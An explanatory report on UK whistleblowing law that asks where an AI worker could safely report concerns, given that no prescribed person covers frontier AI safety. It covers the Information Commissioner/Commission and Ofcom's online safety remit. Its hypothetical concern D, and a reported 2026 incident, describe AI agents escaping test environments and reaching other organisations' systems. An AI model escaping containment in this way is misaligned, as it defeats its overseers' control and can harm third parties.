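# The UK's prescribed persons list and the missing recipient for AI safety disclosures

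## How the UK's list of prescribed persons works

British employment law protects workers who report wrongdoing, known as whistleblowers, from dismissal and other ill-treatment by their employers. What a worker must show to claim that protection depends largely on whom they told. A worker who tells their employer has the fewest conditions to meet. There are only a few more for telling a prescribed person, which is an outside body that a government order names as a recipient for particular matters. It is harder to claim protection after telling anyone else, including a journalist or a public body that the order doesn't name.

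The list of prescribed persons includes regulators of data protection, broadcasting, competition, nuclear sites, food and pensions, as well as ministers, local authorities, members of Parliament and a children's charity. No entry names the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests such models, but it is not on the list and no Act of Parliament sets out its functions. This raises the questions of how much of what an AI worker might need to report already falls to existing prescribed persons, and whether ministers should add AISI or a future AI regulator to the list.

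The law is easier to follow with a case in hand. Imagine an engineer at an AI company in London who has four concerns:

- (A) The company unlawfully used personal data to train a model.
- (B) The company's chatbot produces harmful content for children.
- (C) The company makes false claims to customers about the safety of its product.
- (D) An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing it. The company has also withheld from AISI test results showing that the model has dangerous capabilities.

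Concerns A, B and C each have at least one plausible recipient on the current list. Concern D has no obvious one.

### Who has protection, and for what

The rules are in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (the 1996 Act). The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* inserted this Part, which took full effect in July 1999. The rules apply in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland has its own law.

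The protection covers "workers", a wider class than employees. It includes anyone who contracts to do work personally for someone else, unless the other party is a client or customer of the person's own business. People who have left the job are still covered. *Whistleblowing: Prescribed persons guidance* (Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, 2017) lists several extensions that apply only to whistleblowing, including agency workers and some trainees. An agency contractor hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses would therefore normally have the same protection as the engineer, but an independent researcher who tests the model without a contract to work for the company normally would not.

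A worker who makes a protected disclosure has the right not to suffer detriment, meaning adverse treatment such as the loss of a promotion, because of it. Employees can also claim unfair dismissal, as a government factsheet, *Employment Rights Act 2025: Strengthening protections for whistleblowers*, explains. Workers can enforce these rights only after the event, by bringing a claim to an employment tribunal. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, spoke to 28 whistleblowers for *The role of prescribed persons* (2015). Nine had been suspended or asked to leave, three had gone on extended leave, and three had stayed in their organisations despite suffering detriment. Ten had gone to a tribunal. Twenty-eight interviews cannot show how often employers retaliate, but they do show what workers may go through before the law gives them a remedy.

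Section 43J of the 1996 Act voids any term in an agreement between worker and employer in so far as it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. This matters in AI, where companies guard their research closely, but the section overrides a confidentiality clause only if the disclosure meets the Act's conditions. An engineer who misjudges those conditions may lose an employment claim and also face a claim for breach of contract.

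The first of the conditions concerns content. The worker must make a qualifying disclosure, which is a disclosure of information that the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest and to show a relevant failure. Section 43B lists the kinds of relevant failure:

- a crime
- failure to comply with a legal obligation of any kind
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to anyone's health or safety
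- environmental damage
- sexual harassment, which Parliament added from 6 April 2026
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these.

The failure may be past, present or likely in the future, and it may occur anywhere in the world, so the engineer in London can report what happened at a parent company's data centre in California. A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it, which could exclude someone who passes on official secrets. It also does not qualify if a legal adviser reveals what a client said in confidence.

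The government's current guidance, *Whistleblowing: for prescribed persons* (2026), mentions four factors that a tribunal may consider when assessing the public interest: how many people the wrongdoing affects, how important the affected interest is, whether the wrongdoer acted deliberately, and who the wrongdoer is. The engineer's four concerns should all meet the public interest requirement without much difficulty, because they reach well beyond the engineer's own terms of employment.

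The second set of conditions concerns the recipient. Barristers at Littleton Chambers (2020) describe "three tiers of protection". At the lowest tier, a qualifying disclosure to the employer, or to a lawyer in the course of taking legal advice, becomes a protected disclosure with nothing more to prove. Prescribed persons form the middle tier, and everyone else forms the top one.

### The test for telling a prescribed person

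Section 43F of the 1996 Act governs the middle tier. In order, the engineer would have to establish that:

1. the report was a qualifying disclosure;
2. the recipient was a prescribed person;
3. the engineer reasonably believed that the relevant failure fell within that recipient's description of matters, the part of the order that sets out what each prescribed person may receive;
4. the engineer reasonably believed that the information, and any allegation in it, was substantially true.

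The fourth step is the main requirement that doesn't apply when a worker reports only to their employer. Any qualifying disclosure requires a reasonable belief that the information tends to show a failure, and a worker can believe this about a document without being confident that the document is accurate. For an outside report, the engineer also needs reasonable grounds for believing that the substance of the information is true.

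Section 43F does not require the worker to have told the employer first, to show that reporting externally was reasonable overall, or to have a particular motive. The 1998 wording required good faith, but Parliament removed that requirement in June 2013. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, therefore says that reporting to a prescribed person carries stronger legal protection than reporting to a body that is not on the list.

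Workers often misjudge which body is responsible for what, and the effect of a mistake depends on which step it concerns. Suppose the engineer takes concern B to Ofcom, the communications regulator, whose description of matters includes services regulated by the Online Safety Act 2023. If the chatbot turns out to fall outside that Act, the disclosure can still be protected, because the third step requires only a reasonable belief that the matter is within Ofcom's remit. Now suppose the engineer takes the same concern to AISI, reasonably but wrongly believing that AISI is on the list. Section 43F gives no protection, because the second step requires that the body actually be on the list.

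The National Audit Office gave an example of this second kind of mistake. A dock worker who sees a colleague storing explosives improperly could sensibly tell the police, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency or the Health and Safety Executive, and any of them could look into it. At the time of the Office's report, only the Health and Safety Executive was a prescribed person, so the worker could have relied on section 43F only by reporting to that body.

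The government's public version of the list, *Whistleblowing: list of prescribed people and bodies* (2025), tells readers they "must make sure" they have chosen the correct body. That is sound practical advice but stricter than the law, under which a reasonable mistake about a body's remit does not remove a worker's protection. The 2026 guidance gives the legal test correctly.

It is easy to make a reasonable mistake about what an entry on the list covers. The National Audit Office quoted the researchers Ashley Savage and Richard Hyde, who found the scope of many entries unclear to anyone who did not know the regulator's statutory functions. The Office also surveyed 190 staff at five prescribed persons. Only 42% had heard the term "prescribed person", and 17% of those described it wrongly. A tribunal would have some reason to be lenient with an engineer who misread an entry, since the regulator's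 own staff might do the same.

### Telling anyone else

A disclosure to someone who is neither the employer nor a prescribed person is called a wider disclosure. Section 43G of the 1996 Act can protect it in ordinary cases, and section 43H in exceptionally serious ones. The table compares their conditions with those of section 43F. All three sections require a qualifying disclosure.

| Condition | Prescribed person (43F) | Wider disclosure (43G) | Wider disclosure, exceptionally serious failure (43H) |
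|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Must be on the list | Anyone, subject to reasonableness | Anyone, subject to reasonableness |
| Reasonable belief that the failure is within the recipient's description of matters | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Reasonable belief that the information is substantially true | Required | Required | Required |
| No purpose of personal gain | Not required | Required | Required |
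| Gateway condition | None | One of three (below) | The failure is exceptionally serious |
| Disclosure reasonable in all the circumstances | Not required | Required | Required |

A worker relying on section 43G must meet one of three gateway conditions. One is that the worker reasonably believes the employer will subject them to detriment for telling the employer or a prescribed person. Another is that the worker has already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person. The other applies only where "no person is prescribed" for the relevant failure, and requires the worker to reasonably believe that telling the employer will probably lead to evidence being concealed or destroyed.

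A missing entry in the list therefore closes section 43F, the easier route, but makes section 43G slightly easier to use by making the evidence condition available. This makes sense, because a worker who fears that the company will shred documents does not need to go to a newspaper if a regulator is on the list for the matter, but needs another route if none is.

The second effect only slightly offsets the first. An engineer who meets the evidence condition must still not be acting for personal gain and must persuade a tribunal that the disclosure was reasonable. The condition also adds nothing for workers who qualify through another gateway, as many would, since people who report externally have often complained internally first.

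The evidence condition is also less dependable than it looks. Section 43F depends on what the worker reasonably believed about the recipient's remit, but the evidence condition applies only if nobody is in fact prescribed for the failure, whatever the worker believed. Suppose the engineer sends concern D to a journalist, sure that no entry covers it, and a tribunal later decides that the wide wording of the Health and Safety Executive's entry covered it. The engineer then cannot rely on the evidence condition and needs to meet one of the other two. An entry with unclear scope can therefore hurt a worker who reports elsewhere, even though it helps one who reports to the body itself.

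To decide whether a disclosure was reasonable under section 43G, a tribunal must consider who received the information, how serious the failure is, and whether it is continuing or likely to happen in future. It must also consider whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else. If the worker had already reported the matter, the tribunal looks at what the recipient of that report did or might reasonably have done in response. If that recipient was the employer, the tribunal also looks at whether the worker followed the company's procedure.

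Section 43H drops the gateways and keeps only one of the listed factors, the identity of the recipient. It instead requires the failure to be "of an exceptionally serious nature". The 1996 Act does not define the phrase, and the 2026 guidance leaves tribunals and courts to interpret it case by case. The wording makes seriousness a question of fact, so a worker who reasonably but wrongly thought the failure exceptionally serious would apparently not meet the requirement.

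### The Order and its two columns

The list is a statutory instrument, which is law that a minister makes under powers in an Act, called *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (the Order). It has three short articles and one long table. The first column names the prescribed persons, and the second gives the description of matters for each. A body is a prescribed person only for the matters described beside its name.

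The descriptions are worded in different ways, which affects how much an entry can cover. Some refer to a body of law, as the Information Commissioner's does with legislation on data protection and freedom of information. Others name a subject, such as "child welfare and protection" for the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), the one charity mentioned above. Others refer to the body's functions. The entry for the Office for Environmental Protection covers matters relating to its functions under the Environment Act 2021, and the General Medical Council's includes any activity in relation to which the Council has functions. An open entry like the Council's can expand without amendment whenever Parliament gives the body a new function. A body without a statutory footing, meaning one whose existence, functions or powers no Act sets out, has no statutory functions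 to refer to, so its description would have to name a subject.

In April 2014, the *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2014* introduced an entry for members of the House of Commons that reads "Any matter specified in this column." An MP can therefore receive a disclosure about any matter that another entry covers, but the entry for MPs adds no new subjects.

The Order replaced *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 1999*, which came into force on the same day as the protections and had the same two-column design. Some of today's entries developed from those in the 1999 Order. For example, the Data Protection Registrar was responsible for the matters that now belong to the Information Commissioner. The 1999 table also had a catch-all entry for any body that took over a listed body's functions through legislation, so that workers would not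 lose protection when regulators were reorganised.

By 2014 ministers had amended the old list so often that they replaced it. According to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum* to the Order (2014), the new list contained 60 regulators, three government ministers, 434 local authorities and all 650 MPs, along with the NSPCC, certain auditors, two policing bodies and the National Assembly for Wales. The Department promised to review the list every year with other departments.

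Section 43F lets the Secretary of State change the list by order, without a new Act. The order follows the made negative procedure, in which the minister signs it and lays it before both Houses, and it takes effect on the date it gives unless either House objects in time. According to UK Parliament's record of the *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026*, the minister signed that order on 28 April 2026 and laid it on 1 May. It was due to take effect on 2 June, although the period for objections ran until 1 July. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2025* took effect on 26 June, about six weeks after it was signed on 16 May. The formal steps of adding an AI recipient could therefore be over within two months of a minister deciding to do it.

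Parliament can also change the list directly through an Act. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added words to the Competition and Markets Authority's entry, and an Act creating an AI regulator could add the new body to the list in the same way. Ministers have made many other changes through regulations on other subjects, such as payment services and securitisation, according to the Order's amendment notes.

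The 1996 Act sets no qualifications for a prescribed person. The Secretary of State may specify any "persons or descriptions of persons", so long as the order describes the matters for which each is prescribed. Any criteria come from departmental practice. Officials told the National Audit Office that they considered an organisation's statutory powers and the other prescribed persons in its sector before agreeing to list it. They usually waited for another department to suggest a body, though some organisations had asked to be listed. The officials could not give an example of a request they had turned down. Protect's *Guidance for Prescribed Persons* notes that some regulators and professional bodies are still not on the list, and the charity encourages all of them to apply.

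### What listing leaves unchanged

Adding a body to the list changes the legal position of workers who make disclosures to it, but barely changes that of the body itself. For example, the head of the National Audit Office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is a prescribed person for the proper conduct of public business. The Office's web page *What is whistleblowing?* explains that the whistleblowing legislation gives the Comptroller no additional powers and no duty to investigate every disclosure. According to the 2017 guidance, prescribed persons in general can look into a disclosure only as far as their other statutory functions permit. Most of them must publish an annual report on the disclosures they receive, but the law does not oblige them to act on any particular one.

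A prescribed person's power to act on a disclosure can be severely limited. When the National Audit Office examined the system, the prescribed person for police misconduct was the Independent Police Complaints Commission, which could not investigate a report that came to it directly. It had to send the information to the police force concerned, then wait to see whether the force would record the matter and send it back. Of the 17 whistleblowers who discussed their expectations of prescribed persons in interviews with the Office, 10 were disappointed, most often because they believed nobody had investigated.

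An employment tribunal, rather than the prescribed person, decides whether the worker is protected, and it does so only after the worker has suffered harm that could justify a claim. A new entry for AI safety would establish where the engineer could safely send a report, but any action on that report would depend on the powers and staff the recipient already had.

### Working through concern D

Concern D contains two events, and they fit section 43B in different ways.

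The agent's escape fits best under danger to health or safety. The engineer would need information tending to show that the escape endangered some individual or was likely to. This would be easy to show if the agent had interfered with a hospital's computers. If it had copied itself to a rented server and sat idle until staff deleted it, the engineer would have to argue that losing control of a capable system was itself a danger. That argument is reasonable, because the section requires danger, not injury. But many worries about frontier AI concern grave harms that are not especially probable, and these fit poorly with the word "likely" in the 1996 Act.

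Other kinds of relevant failure may also apply, depending on the facts. If an agent broke into another firm's systems, that might suggest a criminal offence, although the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. The escape might also have put the company in breach of its contract with its cloud provider, and section 43B covers "any legal obligation", which includes contractual duties.

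The withheld results are harder to classify. AISI has no statutory footing and so no statutory power to demand them, which means the company breaches no statutory duty to AISI by withholding them. Withholding them could breach a legal obligation if the company had signed a binding agreement to share results, but a public promise to cooperate would probably not be enough. Otherwise, the engineer would have to rely on deliberate concealment, which counts only if the hidden information itself tends to show a crime, a breach, a danger or one of the other listed failures. Results showing that the model, in a product already on sale, could guide a novice through making a pathogen would arguably show a danger to health, but results showing only that the model was more capable than the company had admitted would not. The engineer would therefore do well to describe the danger before the concealment.

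Assume that the report does qualify. What remains depends on the recipient.

If the Order contained an entry for the safety of frontier AI, the engineer could go immediately to the body named there, without telling the company. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that the information was substantially true and that the matter fell within that body's remit. The engineer could check the first beforehand by rereading the test logs, and the second by rereading the Order's description of the matters the body covers.

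Of the possible recipients, AISI has the most obvious interest in concern D, but today a report to it is a wider disclosure. The engineer must not act for personal gain and must meet one of the gateway conditions. Having raised the matter internally would be enough, as would a reasonable fear of retaliation. The evidence condition might also be met if the company were likely to wipe the agent's logs and no existing entry on the list covered the failure. The disclosure must also be reasonable. The engineer could argue that AISI is a public body with relevant expertise, that telling it is far more cautious than telling a newspaper, and that the danger was serious and might recur. The company could reply that the test results contained a customer's confidential data, or that its own safety team was dealing with the problem and the engineer had ignored the internal procedure.

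Section 43H would exempt the engineer from the gateway requirement, but only if a tribunal agreed that the failure was exceptionally serious. A tribunal hearing the case two years later might not agree if staff had contained the escape within an hour and nobody had been harmed.

On these facts, an engineer who complained internally, waited for an answer and then sent AISI only what it needed to understand the danger would have a good case under section 43G. Protection is therefore still possible despite the missing entry, but it is much harder to predict when the engineer is deciding whether to disclose. An engineer who goes straight to AISI because the danger seems urgent takes a greater risk.

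The company could remove much of that risk. Under section 43C of the 1996 Act, a worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure the employer has authorised is treated as having told the employer. If an AI company's whistleblowing policy named AISI as a contact, its staff's reports to AISI would only have to meet the lowest tier of conditions, with no change to the Order. But workers would depend on the company to write such a policy and keep it in place.

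Without one, it may be legally safer for the engineer to report to a prescribed person with an arguable remit, such as the Health and Safety Executive, than to AISI. A reasonable mistake about the Executive's remit would not remove the engineer's protection under section 43F. The law thus gives the engineer a reason to report an escaped AI agent to a general workplace safety regulator before telling the government's own specialists in testing AI.

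## The Information Commissioner and personal data

Of the engineer's four concerns, Concern A, the unlawful use of personal data to train a model, has the clearest recipient. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* lists the Information Commissioner for "Compliance with the requirements of legislation relating to data protection and to freedom of ...".

Until September 2026 the entry named the Information Commissioner, a single office-holder who had all the regulator's legal powers and ran the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 abolished that office and gave its functions to the Information Commission, whose members take decisions collectively. The transfer took place on 30 September 2026 and did not change the regulator's role or powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission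 succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Amending regulations, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision)* (2026), changed the name in the first column of the Order but not the description of matters, so workers can disclose the same matters to the Commission as they could to the Commissioner.

### What the entry covers

The main data protection laws are the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the British version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Freedom of information law gives the public access to records that public bodies hold, so it rarely matters to someone at a private AI company.

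The entry does not cover everything the Commission regulates. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the Commission also oversees the security of cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines, even where no personal data is involved. The Order mentions network security in the entries for the Health and Safety Executive, the Chief Inspector of Drinking Water and the Energy Secretary, but not in the Commission's. If the engineer's company sold cloud computing and left its systems open to attack, the Commission might have power to act, but a report that involved no personal data would fall outside its entry. The engineer would have to persuade a tribunal that it was reasonable to think the entry covered the report, which should be possible because the Commission regulates the subject.

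### What the engineer would need to show

A company that decides to train a model on personal data takes on a long list of duties under the UK GDPR. These are the ones an AI developer seems most likely to breach:

- The company must have a lawful basis for using the data. For text scraped from the web, developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires a legitimate purpose, a real need for the data, and a judgment that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's.
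- Sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, needs a further legal condition.
- The company must tell people how it uses their data, with some exceptions, and must deal with requests to see, correct or erase it.
- Before starting work that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the company must carry out a data protection impact assessment.
- It must keep the data secure.

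The law also requires personal data to be accurate, a duty that is hard to meet when models generate false claims about real people. The Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25* describes a series of ICO consultations on how the law applies to generative AI, which covered the reputational damage that false output can cause.

The engineer's evidence might include a list of training datasets, the code that collected them, or a log showing that customers' conversations went into training after the customers had opted out. An impact assessment that predates the most sensitive dataset would also help. Such documents show what the company did but may not show that it broke the law, since the company may have written a legitimate interests assessment that the engineer never saw. The engineer would be wise to report which data the company used, when and how, and to mark what is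 inference.

The UK GDPR may not apply if the company trained the model abroad. It covers processing in the context of a UK office's activities, wherever the servers are. If the processing has no such link, the law applies only in certain cases, chiefly where the company offers goods or services to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour there.

How much the engineer hands over also matters. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it, although there are defences, including public interest. An engineer who committed this offence would also lose protection for the disclosure. But under section 131 of the same Act, no legal restriction on disclosure prevents a person from giving the regulator information necessary for its functions. A list of file names and a few redacted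 samples would probably count as necessary, but a copy of the whole training set probably would not.

### How sure the engineer must be: *Barton v Greenwich*

*Barton v Royal Borough of Greenwich* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2015) shows how a report to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fail even when the ICO is the right recipient. Barton was a council tenancy officer and shop steward. In December 2011 a colleague told him that a manager had emailed hundreds of documents to her home account, and that they contained the colleague's personal data. Barton had apparently seen one example. He emailed the ICO the same day and then told senior staff. The council's investigation found that the manager had sent 11 documents to a password-protected account, and that none was confidential.

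A senior manager had meanwhile told Barton not to contact the ICO again about the matter without his line manager's permission. Barton phoned the ICO anyway to ask what to do about that instruction. The council later dismissed him for disobeying the instruction and for an unrelated letter. He was already on a final written warning at the time.

The employment tribunal that first heard the case applied section 43F to the email. The ICO was a prescribed person and the subject was within its remit. The tribunal also accepted that Barton reasonably believed the information tended to show a breach, though it called the point "quite finely balanced". The email failed the last requirement, that Barton reasonably believed the information was substantially true. The tribunal said he had "jumped the gun", because nothing was urgent and he had time to check the colleague's account first. He appealed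 and lost. The summary at the head of the appeal judgment attributes the failure to the lack of a reasonable belief that the information tended to show a breach, but the passages the judgment quotes from the original decision make clear that the email failed on the requirement of substantial truth.

The appeal tribunal held that the telephone call disclosed no information and that Barton could not rely on his earlier email to fill the gap. The first tribunal had added that the ICO was prescribed for compliance with data protection law, not for advice on employment contracts. The Court of Appeal has since rejected a rigid distinction between information and allegations, in a 2018 case that Addleshaw Goddard's *Whistleblowing information and allegations* explains. A tribunal might now be more willing to find that a caller disclosed information, but Barton's question would still be outside the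 ICO's remit. He could have put the same question to a lawyer with much less risk.

The appeal tribunal did not have to decide whether the instruction was lawful, but indicated that it would have upheld the instruction. According to Freeths' *Local Government Employment Review* (2015), this was because the ban was to last only while the council investigated and applied only if the manager did not consent. An AI company could give an engineer the same instruction after a first report. If the engineer then sent the Commission new evidence that met section 43F, a dismissal for sending it should be unfair, but the company would argue that it dismissed the engineer for disobedience.

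*Barton* was decided on its facts and does not set a general standard of proof, but an engineer who ran the training job and saw the dataset is in a much stronger position than one who heard about it from a colleague on the data team. Section 43F does not require a worker to go to the employer first, yet the tribunal held it against Barton that an answer was available internally. An hour spent checking the logs may decide the case, if the engineer can do it without alerting anyone.

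### What the regulator can do with the report

The Commission has strong powers to follow up concern A. It can use an information notice to order a company to supply information, and an assessment notice to audit the company, including by inspecting its systems. Since 5 February 2026 the regulator has also been able to require a company to arrange a report from a third party, as Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner* (2026) records. Such a report could be useful where the breach lies deep in a training pipeline. The 2025 Act also introduced interview notices, which can require current and former staff to answer questions.

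If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also issue an enforcement notice, which may order the company to stop using the data. The notice could be the more serious threat to an AI developer, although it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model the company had already trained. That would depend largely on whether personal data could still be recovered from the model.

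The ICO used these powers sparingly. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, the legal scholar David Erdos (2025) found that it issued no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR in 2024/25 and only two fines, compared with more than 200 fines in each of Germany and Spain. Reprimands fell from 31 to nine. Data protection fines rose to £33.8 million the following year, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026). A single fine for Reddit made up more than £14 million of that, and £18.3 million of the total was still under appeal in July 2026.

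Most whistleblowers' reports to the ICO do not reach an investigation. The ICO's *Whistleblowing disclosures* records 252 disclosures about other organisations in the year to March 2024, up from 225 the year before. The ICO took further action on 44, up from 14 a year earlier, took no further action on 206, and was still assessing the other two. "Further action" includes passing a report to another department. Investigators considered 21 disclosures, and five went to outside regulators or law enforcement agencies. The figures do not show how many reports led to a fine or an order, or how many concerned AI. Later totals appear in the whistleblowing section of the ICO's *Information Commissioner's annual report 2025/26*.

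A disclosure that leads to no further action may still be useful, because the ICO added every disclosure to its intelligence records. It also said that when an organisation reported a breach, it might use a whistleblower's information to focus its questions. This could be valuable with AI developers, because the ICO already supervises them and can compare an engineer's documents with what the company has told it. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that agents had escaped test environments and reached other organisations' systems, the ICO told Reuters that it had "regular proactive supervisory engagement" with developers including those two companies. It was also monitoring the hacking incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports* (2026). The statement did not announce a formal investigation.

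The ICO's work on AI includes supporting innovation as well as supervision. In January 2026 two ministers asked it for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", and *ICO response to government on safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) set out the ICO's plans for the next 12 months. ITPro also reported that the ICO supported a scheme that would temporarily relax parts of data protection law for innovators. An engineer's report might therefore reach an organisation that is trying to help the same industry grow, though the published figures do not show that this has affected how it handles disclosures.

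The new Commission is also under review. An independent investigation upheld multiple allegations about the former Commissioner's conduct, and he resigned. In November 2026 the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan to examine the wider organisation, including how it hears and acts on concerns (Nandy, 2026, *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*). The review is about the regulator's internal culture, so it provides little evidence of how staff treat reports from outside.

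### Does concern D fall within the entry?

For the escaped agent, the answer depends on what data it reached. If it copied customer records from the company's own systems while escaping, the company may have breached its duty to keep personal data secure. The company would also have to notify the Commission, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. An engineer who knew that the company had decided not to notify the Commission could report that as a second failure. If the agent took records from another firm, that firm's security would be in question too, and the AI company might have to explain what lawful basis it had for holding the records.

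The duty to secure personal data applies even when a thief cannot identify anyone from it. In *DSG Retail v Information Commissioner* (2026), attackers took details of more than 5.6 million payment cards from a retailer's card readers but could not identify the cardholders. The retailer argued that the security duty therefore did not apply, but the Court of Appeal found for the ICO, as Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) reports. A company could not safely dismiss an engineer's report by arguing that the agent had copied only account numbers.

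An agent that copied itself to a rented server is a harder case. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so the copy may contain personal data. If the engineer had seen the model reproduce real people's details, they could reasonably report the copying as a possible data breach. Without such evidence, the argument that personal data was breached is speculative.

The withheld test results fit the entry less well, because no data protection law requires a company to share them with AISI. The best argument for including them is that the UK GDPR requires a company's impact assessment to consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which can include physical harm, and frontier developers train their models on large amounts of personal data. On this view, an assessment that left out a known dangerous capability would be defective, and a defective assessment breaches data protection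 law.

This argument fits the wording of the law but is weak for most of the capabilities that worry AI safety researchers. The assessment concerns risks that arise from using personal data. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen probably learned to do so from scientific papers, and would be just as dangerous if the company had removed every name from its training data. The argument is much stronger when the capability involves personal data, for example if tests show that a model can identify strangers from photographs or extract private records from its training set.

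The reasonable belief test gives the engineer some room for error. The ICO's public statement about the hacking incidents would help show that the engineer reasonably believed an escape fell within the ICO's remit. It would help less with the pathogen results, since monitoring a hacking incident does not suggest responsibility for biological risks. If one report covered both, the company could claim it dismissed the engineer over the part outside the ICO's entry, and a tribunal would have to decide which part was the main reason for the dismissal.

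The engineer also could not count on the Commission to pass the results to AISI. Section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for the regulator's staff to disclose confidential information about an identifiable business without lawful authority. The public interest can provide that authority, but the Commission would decide whether to disclose.

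## Ofcom and online safety

Concern B is that the company's chatbot produces harmful content for children. Ofcom, the regulator for broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, may be the right recipient, depending on how the chatbot works. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to a chatbot that searches the web, but may not apply to one that gives a child the same answer from its own model.

In November 2025, the government's public list, *Whistleblowing*, summarised Ofcom's entry as covering telecoms networks and services, broadcasting, media ownership, competition in communications markets, postal services and online safety. The legal wording for online safety is "the regulation of regulated services under the Online Safety Act 2023".

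### From Act to entry

The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. It requires the services it regulates to protect all users from illegal content, and under-18s from some legal content as well (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). On 21 November, a minister signed *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2023*, which added the words quoted above to Ofcom's entry from 27 December. The minister was from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was then responsible for online safety, rather than the department in charge of employment law.

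The companies' duties took effect later, in March 2025 for illegal content and July 2025 for protecting children. Ofcom was therefore on the list for online safety for more than a year before a company could breach the main duties. A worker who learned in 2024 that their employer planned to ignore the new rules could already have reported the likely breach to Ofcom.

The list is not always updated so promptly. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2022* added postal services and video-sharing platforms to Ofcom's entry from January 2023. By then, Ofcom had regulated post for 11 years and video-sharing platforms for two.

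The 2023 order had to add only one line, because the Online Safety Act had already defined the services and given Ofcom its functions. The line uses the Act's definition of "regulated service", so if Parliament or ministers widen that definition, Ofcom's entry should cover the added services without another order.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act regulates online services, not AI models. A chatbot comes under it by being one of three kinds of service, or part of one, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025):

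- User-to-user services let people share content with other users. A chatbot can fall into this group if users can share its output with one another.
- Search services let people search more than one website or database. This group includes chatbots that look up answers on the live web.
- Services that publish pornographic content, including through a chatbot, must use "highly effective age assurance", meaning reliable age checks.

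A chatbot is outside the Act only if it interacts with no one but the individual user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

A general-purpose assistant may search the web for one answer and rely on its model for the next. MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* reports that Ofcom has acknowledged that chatbots such as ChatGPT are a grey area. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes a later update in which Ofcom wrote that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet "are not generally in scope". A search function can apparently bring a chatbot under the Act without bringing in everything it produces.

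Ofcom encountered this limit in one of its first investigations of AI services. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* reports that in January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X over the Grok chatbot and Novi Ltd over Joi.com. Novi runs a companion chatbot service, and Wiggin reports that the case concerns its age checks. The X case concerns sexualised images that Grok created. X is a social network, so images posted there are content shared between users. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation in October.

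### The 2026 power to cover more chatbots

In March 2026 two ministers acknowledged that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI and set out their remedy (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The following month Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The section lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and of AI services being used to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include terrorism and child sexual abuse offences. Both Houses must approve the regulations.

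Section 216A gave ministers a power but placed no new duties on chatbot companies. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use that power. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and covers chatbots, generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Ministers plan to lay regulations during 2027, so standalone chatbots remain outside the Act for now.

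Even then, the regulations may not cover all of concern B. Services already under the Act must also protect children from some legal content, such as material that promotes eating disorders or depicts serious violence, but section 216A covers only illegal content and priority offences. A standalone chatbot that gives a 13-year-old tips on extreme dieting could therefore stay outside Ofcom's remit.

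The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 might fill part of this gap. It lets ministers restrict children's access to particular online services or features, and the government's consultation asked about limits on chatbots, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). But *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports that a minister has described the planned ban on social media for under-16s as covering user-to-user platforms where people can post material. A standalone chatbot would not fit that description.

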